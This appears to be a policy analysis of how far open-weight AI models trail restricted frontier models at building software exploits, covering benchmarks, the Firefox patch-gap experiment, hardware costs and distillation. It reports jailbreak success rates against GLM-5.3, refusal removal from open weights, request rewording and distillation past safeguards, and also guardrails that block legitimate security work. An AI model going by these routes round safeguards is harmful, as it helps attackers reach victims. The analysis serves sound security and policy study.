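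Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 vulnerability reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34 he reviewed, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were real but minor, and nine were still undecided. Since late October, the project has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only as public issues, because so many were arriving from all sources.

Anthropic says 94.2% of its findings are true positives, but that figure covers only the 6,376 findings that outside security firms had checked, and it counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix as valid. This may help explain why the figure seems inconsistent with the curl results. Curl may also be unusual, since security researchers have examined it so often that few serious flaws are likely to remain. A more general problem is that Claude tends to rate flaws as more severe than maintainers do. In one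 analysis that KIberblick mentions, Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as critical or high, while the maintainers gave that rating to 51.3%.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. That may be right, but a successful head start for defenders would produce the same result, because they would have fixed the flaws before attackers could use them. KIberblick notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its post with an advertisement for its own product, which may explain some of the sharpness of its criticism.

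Between 8 September and 2 November, the dashboard gained 11,813 findings, while the ledger gained only 15 fixes. At that pace, holding Mythos Preview back for a few more months would have done little for open-source software unless someone also paid for more people to check and repair it. Large partners such as Microsoft and Cisco have their own engineers and may have done much better, but their fixes don't appear in the ledger.

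### Anthropic's analysis of GLM-5.3

The best evidence that the head start ended in August comes from Anthropic. Fasano and colleagues ran GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which tests models on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and counted only complete exploits. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Chance could easily produce a difference that small.

*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) also reports results on 100 tasks based on open-source programs, in which the model had to take full control of what a program does next. GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 never succeeded. Success rates of 4% and 6% are low, but an attacker who can try many targets may need only a few successes.

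The researchers then used GLM-5.3 as an attacker might. In one day, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention, it found several unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maker. A smaller version of the model turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack in eight hours, a run that would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

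The gap looks much wider in tests by CAISI, the American testing body that put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best US models. GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% on ExploitBench and 9.4% on ExploitGym, while the best US scores were 100% and 44.4%. CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave credit for partial progress, so its scores aren't comparable with Anthropic's. More importantly, Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with a model from April, while CAISI compared it with the best US models it had tested by September. An open model had reached the capability that Anthropic first restricted, but the restriction on newer models still withheld a good deal of additional capability.

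GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak. In a simulation that ran no code, three simple techniques got the model to take part in an attack 64%, 92% and 100% of the time. None of the techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. These rates measure how often the model complied and don't show whether the attacks would have worked. Versions of GLM-5.3 with the refusals removed were online within days of its release.

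Two of the three techniques need control that Anthropic doesn't give its users. These two would probably defeat any open-weight model's refusals, however carefully its developer had trained it. The comparison therefore partly reflects the difference between open and closed models, and only partly how careful each developer was. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, but those protect only the service that Z.ai runs itself.

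Anthropic has a commercial interest here because it sells access to closed models, and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. Vonk points out that the analysis ends with a call for governments to test GLM-5.3's successors, and that it includes the claim that Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards" but omits the two weeks Z.ai spent on safety work. Anthropic also benefits if people believe Mythos Preview was dangerous enough to justify its launch.

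Anthropic's interest is a reason to be careful with the policy conclusions, but much less of a reason to doubt the measurements. CAISI, Japan's AI Safety Institute and Epoch AI all independently found that GLM-5.3 was a large step forward for open models. The central result is also slightly awkward for Anthropic, since holding back a model it considered exceptionally dangerous kept the capability from the public for less than five months.

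### Epoch AI's Firefox experiment

Chmura predicted in April that attackers would increasingly exploit flaws that were already known but not yet patched. In October, Epoch AI tested a version of this kind of attack with GLM-5.3. Open-source developers often publish a fix in their code before users receive the update, a delay called the patch gap. During that time, an attacker who reads the fix can work out the flaw and attack people who still have the old version.

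*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 compromised all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, given only the information that was public when each version came out. Each compromise cost about $1,000 and let an attacker read files on a user's computer if the user simply visited a web page. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours per version, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours.

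The $1,000 excludes setup costs. The team spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preliminary tests and building a realistic environment. They set out to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but such a hacker might struggle to do the same preparation. They also spent around $100,000 on similar attacks on Chrome, all of which failed.

The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in the 27 October Firefox release. The fix should make similar attacks harder in the future.

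Neither Z.ai nor any company that hosted GLM-5.3 for the experiment refused a request. The researchers described the work as a security exercise but otherwise behaved like attackers. The result supports Anthropic's finding that the safeguards were weak, and it comes from an organisation that doesn't sell a rival model. It also suggests that hosting companies could provide some of the oversight that open models lose, but don't.

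The experiment suggests that the value of a head start depends on how quickly fixes reach users. Project Glasswing produces fixes, many of them public. Slow updates were a modest risk while only vetted users had a model that could turn a fix into an attack. By September anyone could rent such a model, so defenders now have to deliver fixes faster to get the same benefit from each discovery. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but the model needed less than two days to turn a fix into an attack. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. They do not say whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

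### Would an open-weight Mythos in April have been tolerable?

Lambert claimed that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked, based on what followed GLM-5.3's release. He reasoned that GLM-5.3 had reached the level at which people expected a catastrophe, yet more than a month after its weights came out, there was little public sign of change.

Lambert was responding to strong predictions. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, had said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected "chaos", because attackers would know of previously undiscovered flaws in almost all software. Lambert considers Mowshowitz's prediction closer to reasonable.

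The argument has two weaknesses. First, a month is very little time, because criminals have to learn to use a new model and victims often discover a break-in months later. Second, conditions had changed since April. When GLM-5.3 came out, large software companies had spent almost five months searching their code with Mythos Preview, so the calm could be a result of the restriction that Lambert thinks was barely needed.

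The strength of the second objection depends on what defenders fixed. The open-source figures support Lambert's view, because a few hundred repairs can't have made the world's software much safer. Private repairs at companies like Microsoft might have, but nobody outside those companies knows how many there were.

In what people in the industry call "Black October", a series of critical flaws was disclosed, including PHP2Shell and one in GitLab, and thieves then stole billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. On 30 October Lambert wrote that he was no longer sure "fine" was the right word. He now expects a costly change in how companies make and maintain software, with a period of turbulence. But he notes that the damage so far has mostly affected companies that run large digital products, and he thinks people will muddle through.

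He also makes the fair point about Epoch AI's experiment that an exploit is only one step in an attack. A criminal still has to get people to visit the web page and then has to make money from their files.

No public report appears to have traced any of the October incidents to an open-weight model. PHP2Shell and the GitLab flaw were disclosures, so defenders may have found them first. The Record reported in November that the FBI had blamed North Korea for the Binance theft. Binance says the thieves hijacked an AI tool, but security executive Ori Segal says it was one of Binance's own.

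An earlier case comes closer. According to Axios, researchers at the security company Dream found in August that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Open-source agents can also run on closed models, so the attackers may not have used open weights. They can't have downloaded GLM-5.3's weights, because Z.ai had not yet published them.

Lambert also observed in early October that closed models were behind most documented AI attacks, according to a summary on Donweb's blog. If so, many attackers still find closed models good enough and accessible enough. But the record is biased toward closed models, because OpenAI and Anthropic can see what their users do and publish reports about it, while nobody has logs from an open model running on a criminal's own machine.

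People on the other side mostly predict something milder than Wiblin did. On 17 August Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, which like Anthropic sells closed models, warned that open models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Lambert expected an acceleration too. They disagree about how large it will be and whether society can absorb it, and one autumn of evidence can't settle either question.

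Saxe raises a different objection in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. He thinks the danger is that criminals can privately run teams of agents that help with every stage of ordinary cybercrime, from breaking in to spreading through a network. In his view, no single task, such as building an exploit, holds cybercrime back. GLM-5.2 was already good enough in June to start providing this kind of help. If he is right, the argument about Mythos is largely beside the point, because restricting Mythos Preview protected against one kind of attack but did not delay a different and possibly larger threat.

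Lambert answers such worries by saying that open models also help defenders and so provide balance. Clem Delangue of Hugging Face agrees, and says that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. According to The Next Web, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Repairs under Project Glasswing have been slow, which supports Papadatos, at least for organisations without large security teams.

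### Who switched to open models?

The clearest case in 2026 of restrictions moving a user to an open model is still Hugging Face's switch to GLM-5.2 after closed models refused to help it investigate a break-in. No public evidence about attackers making a similar switch is nearly as direct.

The available evidence comes mainly from criminal forums. Jason Baker of the security firm GuidePoint told Axios that hackers in Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*). Roye Bass of Halcyon, which tracks ransomware, said criminals who used to buy custom-made malicious models or stolen access to closed ones could now build their own tools with GLM-5.2.

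This shows that criminals were interested in GLM-5.2, and probably that some used it, but not that restrictions drove them to it. GLM-5.2 cost about half as much to run as the leading closed models, so criminals had a reason to want it even without restrictions. Those who had been buying stolen access to closed models were already getting around the restrictions. An open model is more convenient for them and harder to trace, but it may not let them do anything new.

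Baker also said that many of the AI-made exploits and malicious programs researchers had seen in real attacks "just aren't that good right now", and that most criminals lacked the skill to use the models on a large scale. Baker said this in June, before GLM-5.3, but it suggests that well under 100% of refused attackers successfully switch.

The timing makes it hard to tell why ordinary users rushed to open models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 one day after the US government restricted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and Anthropic suspended Fable 5, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. The rush that followed could have been a response to the restriction, to a cheap and capable new model, or to both. A survey of people who had been refused would help separate these causes, but criminals are unlikely to answer honestly.

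### The missing comparison

Nobody can say how much harm the restriction on Mythos Preview prevented, because we can't observe 2026 without it. It also depends on what Anthropic would have done instead. If Anthropic would have sold the model to everyone with safeguards like Fable 5's, the restriction delayed public access by only 63 days, and the safeguards would have stopped some misuse anyway. If the alternative is Lambert's thought experiment, in which the weights leak, the delay is the full 143 days. But Anthropic doesn't publish its weights, so that comparison is a better test of its security against theft than of its decision to limit access.

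Attackers might also have found many of the same flaws without Mythos. Researchers could already do so with other tools, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), and the security firm Aisle claimed in June that its own system beat Mythos in several tests. By November Anthropic had marked 1,654 findings in its ledger as duplicates. Other people had presumably reported some of these flaws first. But finding a flaw is easier than building an exploit for it, and before April no model could reliably build exploits.

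By early December the weights had been public for only 14 weeks. Some groups may be saving what they have found for a valuable target, and investigators may never learn which model an attacker used.

Researchers might narrow the range by comparing how often attackers exploit flaws in software that Glasswing partners scanned and in similar software that they didn't scan, before and after 28 August. This test would be imperfect, because the partners include some of the companies with the best security teams in the world, and their software would probably have been exploited less often even without Mythos.

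## Does an equal score mean equal access in practice?

Some users may be unable to run an open model on their own computers even if it matches a closed one on a test, because the largest open models need far more memory than a home computer has. But anyone can rent suitable hardware by the hour, and open models tend to cost less to run and refuse fewer requests. For a task that closed models refuse, a weaker open model may already be the most capable tool a user can get.

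### How much memory a large model needs

To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to keep all the model's parameters in fast memory. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes at 8 bits (one byte) each, or 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. Nvidia's RTX 5090, one of the best graphics cards for home computers, has 32 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3 would need 88 of these cards at 8 bits or 44 at 4 bits, before counting the extra memory a model uses while it runs.

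Moonshot published the weights at 4 bits, so the smaller figure is the realistic one. Even so, vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of a popular program for running open models, warns that the model barely fits on a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips. With B200 chips, it needs at least 16. Kimi K3 uses only 16 of its 896 "experts" (separate blocks of weights) for each token. This saves a lot of computing but not much memory, because the next token may need different experts.

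GLM-5.3, the strongest open model for building exploits, is much smaller. It needs about 743 gigabytes of memory at 8 bits per weight, according to Spheron, a company that rents out servers. At 4 bits it would still need 12 RTX 5090s. Storing weights less precisely can make a model worse, but the loss is often small. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at 8 bits instead of the original 16 and still reproduced Z.ai's own scores on two benchmarks.

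### How long until it runs at home?

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single RTX 5090 graphics card, which then cost less than $2,500, could run open models as good as the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a small Qwen3 model from July 2025 scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, almost eight months after OpenAI's o1 scored 52. Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag on real work may be longer.

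Epoch AI's list of research on open-weight models includes no newer estimate. The lag for a single home graphics card may have grown since then because the leading open models have become so large. In the conference talk *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) forecast that one RTX 5090 would run a model as good as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. CAISI had put GLM-5.2 four to six months behind closed models, so the total lag would be about two years.

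People who can spend more on hardware don't have to wait as long. Z.ai also released GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model with 320 billion parameters. The programmer who writes jyn.dev estimated in September 2026 that it would run on hardware costing $5,000 to $15,000. According to the hosting company Featherless, the model scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, the same as Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 was about three months older, although another closed model may have reached that score earlier.

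That is a general score, and jyn.dev had no hacking scores for GLM-5.3-Flash. But Anthropic found that a smaller version of GLM-5.3 could turn a known Chrome flaw into a working attack, which suggests that a model doesn't need to be enormous to be dangerous.

### Renting a server instead

Most users don't need to own the hardware. Google Cloud supported Kimi K3 from the day its weights came out. In late November 2026, Spheron charged $38.96 an hour for a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, enough to run GLM-5.3 at 8 bits. Renting it for two days would cost about $1,870, less than an RTX 5090 did in 2025. Hosting companies such as Featherless also run open models, so their customers don't have to set up a server.

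Setting up a rented server takes some skill, but much of the work is already done. vLLM published a command for starting Kimi K3, along with packages containing the other software it needs. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), written after the break-in at Hugging Face, is a guide to help security teams set up their own open model in advance. An attacker can follow the same kind of instructions, and usually has more time to prepare than someone responding to a break-in.

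Renting brings back some risk of being caught, because the hosting company can investigate an account and cut it off. But no host refused a request in Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, so for now this obstacle is more potential than real. It probably matters most to criminals who worry about being traced but can't afford their own server. For everyone else, hardware adds little to the measured lag.

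### Cheap attempts

Open models can also make an attack cheaper. AISI gave each model 100 million tokens for an attempt to attack one of its simulated networks. At the developers' advertised prices, that many tokens would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI ran the open models through other companies, so its actual costs may have been different.

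AISI also compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

| Closed model | Cost per task | Open model | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 |

Some of the saving comes from the open models' later release. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of about five to ten a year. At that rate, the price would fall by a factor of 1.7 to 2.2 over the four months between Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 was cheaper by a factor of 1.8 on the simulated network, so its saving may owe as much to its being newer as to its being open. DeepSeek V4-Pro was almost 45 times cheaper than Opus 4.5 on the tasks they both solved, far more than five months of normal progress would explain.

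An attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro on the network 71 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs would help greatly if each had a small, independent chance of success, but V4-Pro did worse on "The Last Ones" than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all 71 runs might fail at the same difficult step. Low prices help more with work the model can already do, such as searching thousands of companies for a common weakness, and matter much less to an intelligence agency planning one valuable break-in.

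### What GLM-5.2 refuses

How often an open model refuses depends a lot on how users phrase their requests. When CAISI sent GLM-5.2 30 hacking requests that clearly stated a malicious purpose, it refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. But GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI gave it ten exploit-building tasks from ExploitBench.

This probably explains why the same model refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking tasks. It seems to refuse more because of openly stated bad intent than because of the work itself, and an attacker has no reason to state that intent. Defenders also benefit, since they often need to handle the same exploits.

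GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models, though less often than other Chinese models. The US models had the same safeguards as their public versions. Jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. CAISI didn't score accuracy, so the results don't show how useful GLM-5.2's answers would be.

CAISI treats these results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because users can also remove refusals from downloaded weights. According to jyn.dev, though, models altered this way will probably score slightly lower on hacking tests and might be worse at malicious tasks they weren't trained on. CAISI didn't test any altered versions, so its capability scores may slightly overstate what an attacker would get from one.

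### Better software around the same model

A model's test score also depends on its harness, the software that directs its work. A harness for finding software flaws might divide a large program into parts, prompt the model to examine each one, run the inputs it suggests and discard those that don't cause a crash. The model then has to solve a series of small problems instead of managing the whole search.

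There is limited public evidence that a better harness can make up for a weaker model. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the security company Aisle took the vulnerable code from Anthropic's showcased examples and gave it to a range of small, cheap models. Those models didn't have to search a whole program for the code, so the test doesn't show that a better harness would let them match Mythos. In June, Aisle made a more relevant claim, that its own system had beaten Mythos in several tests. Aisle has an interest in showing that its software matters more than the model, but the claim is plausible for this kind of work, because a good harness can filter out many of the model's mistakes.

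A harness that retries failed steps can narrow the gap between a weaker and a stronger model without changing either one. Without retries, a model that succeeds at 95% of steps finishes a 32-step attack about 19% of the time, and one that succeeds at 99% finishes about 72% of the time. If the harness checks each step and retries a failed one once, and the attempts are independent, the weaker model's success rate per step rises to 99.75%. It then finishes the whole attack 92% of the time, compared with 99.7% for the stronger model using the same harness. The gap shrinks from 53 percentage points to about 7.

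Retrying works only if the harness can detect a failure and a failed step does no lasting damage. Both are often true when someone is building an exploit on their own computer, but less likely inside a company's network, where one mistake may set off an alarm. Retries also can't supply a missing skill. Kimi K3 built no complete exploits in 41 ExploitBench tasks, and if it lacked the skill to finish one, extra attempts would achieve little.

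Closed models can use better harnesses too, so the frontier may move up at the same time. But if a harness lets an open model do a task that only a restricted model could do before, the head start on that task ends, even if a newer closed model can do something harder. This can happen without warning, because someone can build a better harness for weights that have been public for months.

### What a refused user would get from a closed model

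CAISI tested US models with their system-level safeguards off, which is the right way to compare capability, but most people can use only the versions with safeguards on. Someone choosing a tool for a sensitive task has to consider both how capable each model is and how often it will help.

Suppose a closed model can solve 60% of a set of tasks but refuses a third of them, and the refusals are spread evenly. The user then gets solutions to only 40%. An open model that solves 50% and refuses nothing is the better tool, even though it is less capable. In general, the open model wins if the closed model's refusal rate is higher than

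1 − (open model's score / closed model's score)

By this rule, Kimi K3, which scored 32% on ExploitBench, would have been the better choice in July if the leading US models, which scored 76.2%, refused more than 58% of tasks. In August, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%, so GLM-5.3 would have been the better choice if Mythos 5 refused more than 30%. The rule is only a rough guide, because ExploitBench gives credit for partial exploits and real refusals aren't spread evenly. But it shows that as open models get closer to the frontier, even fairly light safeguards on frontier models can make open models the better choice for the tasks those safeguards affect.

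Filters can interrupt long tasks even if they rarely block any single request. If a filter blocked 2% of steps at random, about 52% of 32-step jobs would run uninterrupted. An honest user who reads attack code all day may therefore find a closed model unusable, even if it answers most questions.

The lag can become negative for requests that a frontier model blocks. Claude Fable 5 passed such requests to Claude Opus 4.8, and TechRadar reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has similar protections against hacking requests. In CAISI's July tests, Opus 4.8 scored 38% on ExploitBench with its system-level safeguards off. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% in Z.ai's test and 61.1% in CAISI's. The tests weren't identical, but the difference is large. From the end of August, someone whose exploit request was passed to Opus 4.8 would probably have got better help from GLM-5.3, even if Opus 4.8 had answered in full.

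Some security workers are already in this position. Krell of Suzu Labs told SC Media that he still uses Claude Opus 4.6 because newer models' guardrails increasingly block legitimate analysis of exploit code. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 is the best closed model Krell can use for this work, the lag ended for him when GLM-5.2 came out in June, even though CAISI put that model four months behind the frontier.

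A restriction can still help in this case. A lag of zero or less gives refused users a strong reason to switch, which raises the earlier formula's share of users who do. But the restriction's benefit also depends on what they could have done with the unrestricted closed model. An attacker who moves from Mythos 5 with safeguards to GLM-5.3 gets a better tool, but one that is still worse than Mythos 5 without safeguards.

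The effective lag therefore varies between users. Someone with vetted access can use much more of a closed model's ability, so the open alternative is further behind for them. The hacker who broke into at least 14 companies also had little reason to switch to an open model, because rewording requests was enough to get help from GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The lag is more likely to be zero or negative for people whom the safeguards stop, including defenders who won't lie about their work.

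## What sets the length of the lag, and could it change?

Most open developers have far less computing power than closed ones, which lengthens the lag, but they can shorten it by learning from what closed developers have already done. Since early 2025 the lag has mostly been a few months. It could grow in 2027, because in autumn 2026 Anthropic made its models harder to copy and the US government made it harder for Chinese developers to rent advanced chips. It could also vanish if a company with frontier-level computing power published the weights of its best model.

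### Computing power

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). OpenAI spent even more. More computing power lets a company train bigger models and run more experiments to find out which methods work.

A developer with less computing power can try to catch up by inventing better methods, copying other people's, or training on a stronger model's answers. Any of these shortens the lag only if it helps that developer more than it helps the leader. If both become twice as efficient, a leader with ten times the computing power keeps its tenfold advantage.

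Technical innovation probably doesn't favour open-weight developers, who have less money than closed ones. Moonshot says it made Kimi K3's training about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, but closed developers find efficiency gains too. They can also test more ideas and pay researchers more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

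Copying closed models is a more promising way to shorten the lag. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months and with few public details. But even a developer who knew exactly how a new closed model worked would need perhaps three months to train its own, and closed developers would keep improving their models in the meantime.

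Epoch AI tentatively concludes that training on stronger models' answers can save several times the computing power, though probably not ten times. It also guesses that the lag has stayed steady because the gap in computing power has. An example with invented numbers shows how the lag would depend on that gap. Suppose every developer's effective computing power (its hardware multiplied by the efficiency of its methods) grows tenfold a year. A developer with a tenth as much as the leader would be a year behind. If training on the leader's answers quadrupled its effective computing power, the gap would shrink to 2.5-fold, or about five months. If the hardware gap then doubled, or the gain from the leader's answers fell from fourfold to twofold, the lag would grow to about eight months.

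The hardware gap may be growing. American companies are building enormous data centres, while export controls limit which chips Chinese companies can buy. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening". Closed developers can also use their best models to speed up their own research. But Chinese companies rent chips abroad, and in July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, Constantin reported.

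Computing power doesn't fully explain the length of the lag. Amazon owns some of the world's largest data centres, yet its open model Ergo was about three months further behind the frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Post-training

A developer can also improve a model it already has. Z.ai says all of GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 came from post-training, the training that follows a model's main training run. According to Z.ai's model card, GLM-5.2 could complete 39 ExploitGym tasks in six hours, and GLM-5.3, released two months later, could complete 130. The CyberGym score for triggering known flaws rose much less, from 77.2% to 84.5%.

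Z.ai had the model attempt a larger and more varied set of tasks in simulated workspaces and rewarded it for succeeding. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai needed more workspaces than its staff could build, so it had AI agents build some. A separate agent graded the attempts. Z.ai used the grader's verdicts only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one.

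Z.ai deliberately added tasks that rewarded the model for finding security flaws, but it hadn't planned for the model to become so much better at exploiting them. The company's description of the hacking ability as "emergent" is therefore only partly right.

Post-training can therefore shorten the lag in one skill quickly. In May 2026, Dario Amodei said China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). By the end of August, anyone could download a model that built exploits almost as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced less than five months earlier. Amodei's estimate may have been right in May and since gone out of date.

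Post-training helps open developers catch up only if they gain more from it than closed developers, who also use it. Open developers may gain more, because they can see which skills the leaders' training produced and concentrate on those. They can also buy practice tasks from American data companies, although Lambert is unsure how large that trade is.

Post-training seems to improve general knowledge less than it improves skills that a computer can check automatically, such as building exploits. GLM-5.3 scored well below other leading models on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall. Open-weight models are therefore likely to catch up first on the skills that can be checked automatically.

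### Distillation

Distillation, or training one model on a stronger model's outputs, is legal and common. Companies often distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about Chinese developers distilling American models without permission, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict.

Anthropic has made the most detailed allegations. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios later accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on Fable's best answers, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

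Public documents confirm the practice, but on a much smaller scale. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other records for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages, then used them to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese. These examples show that Chinese developers distil American models, but not that the leading open models depend on distillation.

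A US official told Reuters that the American government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Lambert also thinks distillation isn't the main factor, because a company can't distil the workspaces and infrastructure that GLM-5.3's training needed.

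The best evidence that distillation matters is what happened when it became harder. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that new measures had cut the data distillers collected by about 90 to 99%. These measures include stopping users from editing a conversation's history to extract Claude's reasoning, and charging for some malicious requests even when they return nothing useful (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). In late November, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.ai had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a delay that an anonymous source blamed partly on better safeguards against distillation.

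That evidence comes from one source and covers one delay, and Z.ai still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month. A 90% cut may also leave enough data to be useful. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, while about 4 billion were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models. Cutting 100 billion by 90% leaves 10 billion, and cutting it by 99% leaves 1 billion. A much larger model with a wider range of skills would probably need more tokens than those smaller models did.

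Distillation may copy common skills better than rare ones, as The Decoder suggested for Kimi K3, because Claude's classifiers keep advanced exploits out of the answers developers can train on. But Anthropic alleges that Z.ai distilled the hacking capabilities of leading US models. If so, some examples may have got past the safeguards, or useful parts of hacking may look harmless to a classifier.

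A narrow skill may be easier to copy than a broad range of skills if a developer can get the examples. Epoch AI expects the largest savings when a developer cares only about specific skills. The protection therefore comes from the safeguards that keep exploits out of the frontier model's answers, and it weakens once a developer can train on automatically checked hacking tasks instead.

### What open developers choose to publish

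Z.ai's two-week delay before publishing GLM-5.3's weights accounted for about a tenth of the 143-day head start. Z.ai could wait longer, but it would have commercial reasons not to. Lambert says benchmark results directly affect its share price, and a model released several months late may no longer look impressive. A delay by one company also achieves little if another publishes an equally capable model in the meantime.

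Moonshot tried to reduce its model's ability to exploit flaws. While extending Kimi K3's post-training to make Kimi K3.1 Pro, it found that the model kept getting better at this. It traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in post-training (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). For the open release, Moonshot removed both from training but kept ordinary coding tasks.

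Moonshot measured the effect with an unpublished test based on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to run its own code on the target.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

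Removing the data doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the unfiltered version had gained 57 points over Kimi K3, and the filtering removed only about a sixth of that gain. DeepSeek's open model is also ahead of the released version in Moonshot's own figures, so an attacker could recover about half of the lost ability by downloading DeepSeek's model instead.

It's also unclear how long the effect would last. Anyone with suitable hacking tasks and enough computing power could train the published weights further. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted that kind of training quite well, but they had never learned much about the dangerous subject. Kimi K3.1 Pro already solves four tasks in five, so an attacker would be improving a skill the model already has.

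The principle behind the removal could matter more than the 9.5 points. Moonshot says it doesn't want open weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. If every open developer stayed behind such models, the hacking lag could not fall below three months. But the comparison rests on a private test, so outsiders can't check it, and nothing obliges Moonshot to repeat it. Z.ai, Moonshot's closest rival, had deliberately trained for finding flaws two months earlier.

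The lag also depends on which companies publish weights, and their policies often change. In July 2024 Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wrote an essay calling open-source AI "the path forward". By April 2026 Meta was reportedly planning to keep its next generation closed, at least at first, with open versions "eventually". Baidu moved toward open releases after DeepSeek-R1's success. Alibaba publishes most of its models but keeps its best ones closed.

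Lambert observed in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (February 2026) that all the open models people were discussing came from China, whereas previously they had almost always been Llamas. Two US models, Ergo from Amazon and Beam from the startup Reflection AI, have since made the field less dependent on China. Zhou reports that Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI. Nvidia has a lasting reason to support open models because people need chips to run them.

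Some developers attach conditions to the weights they publish. Kimi K3's weights came with a restrictive licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. A licence can keep a law-abiding company from using a model, but it won't stop a criminal who has downloaded it.

### What closed developers keep back

Published estimates of the lag count only released models, so they miss what unreleased ones can do. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders cannot work out how far open models trail on this capability.

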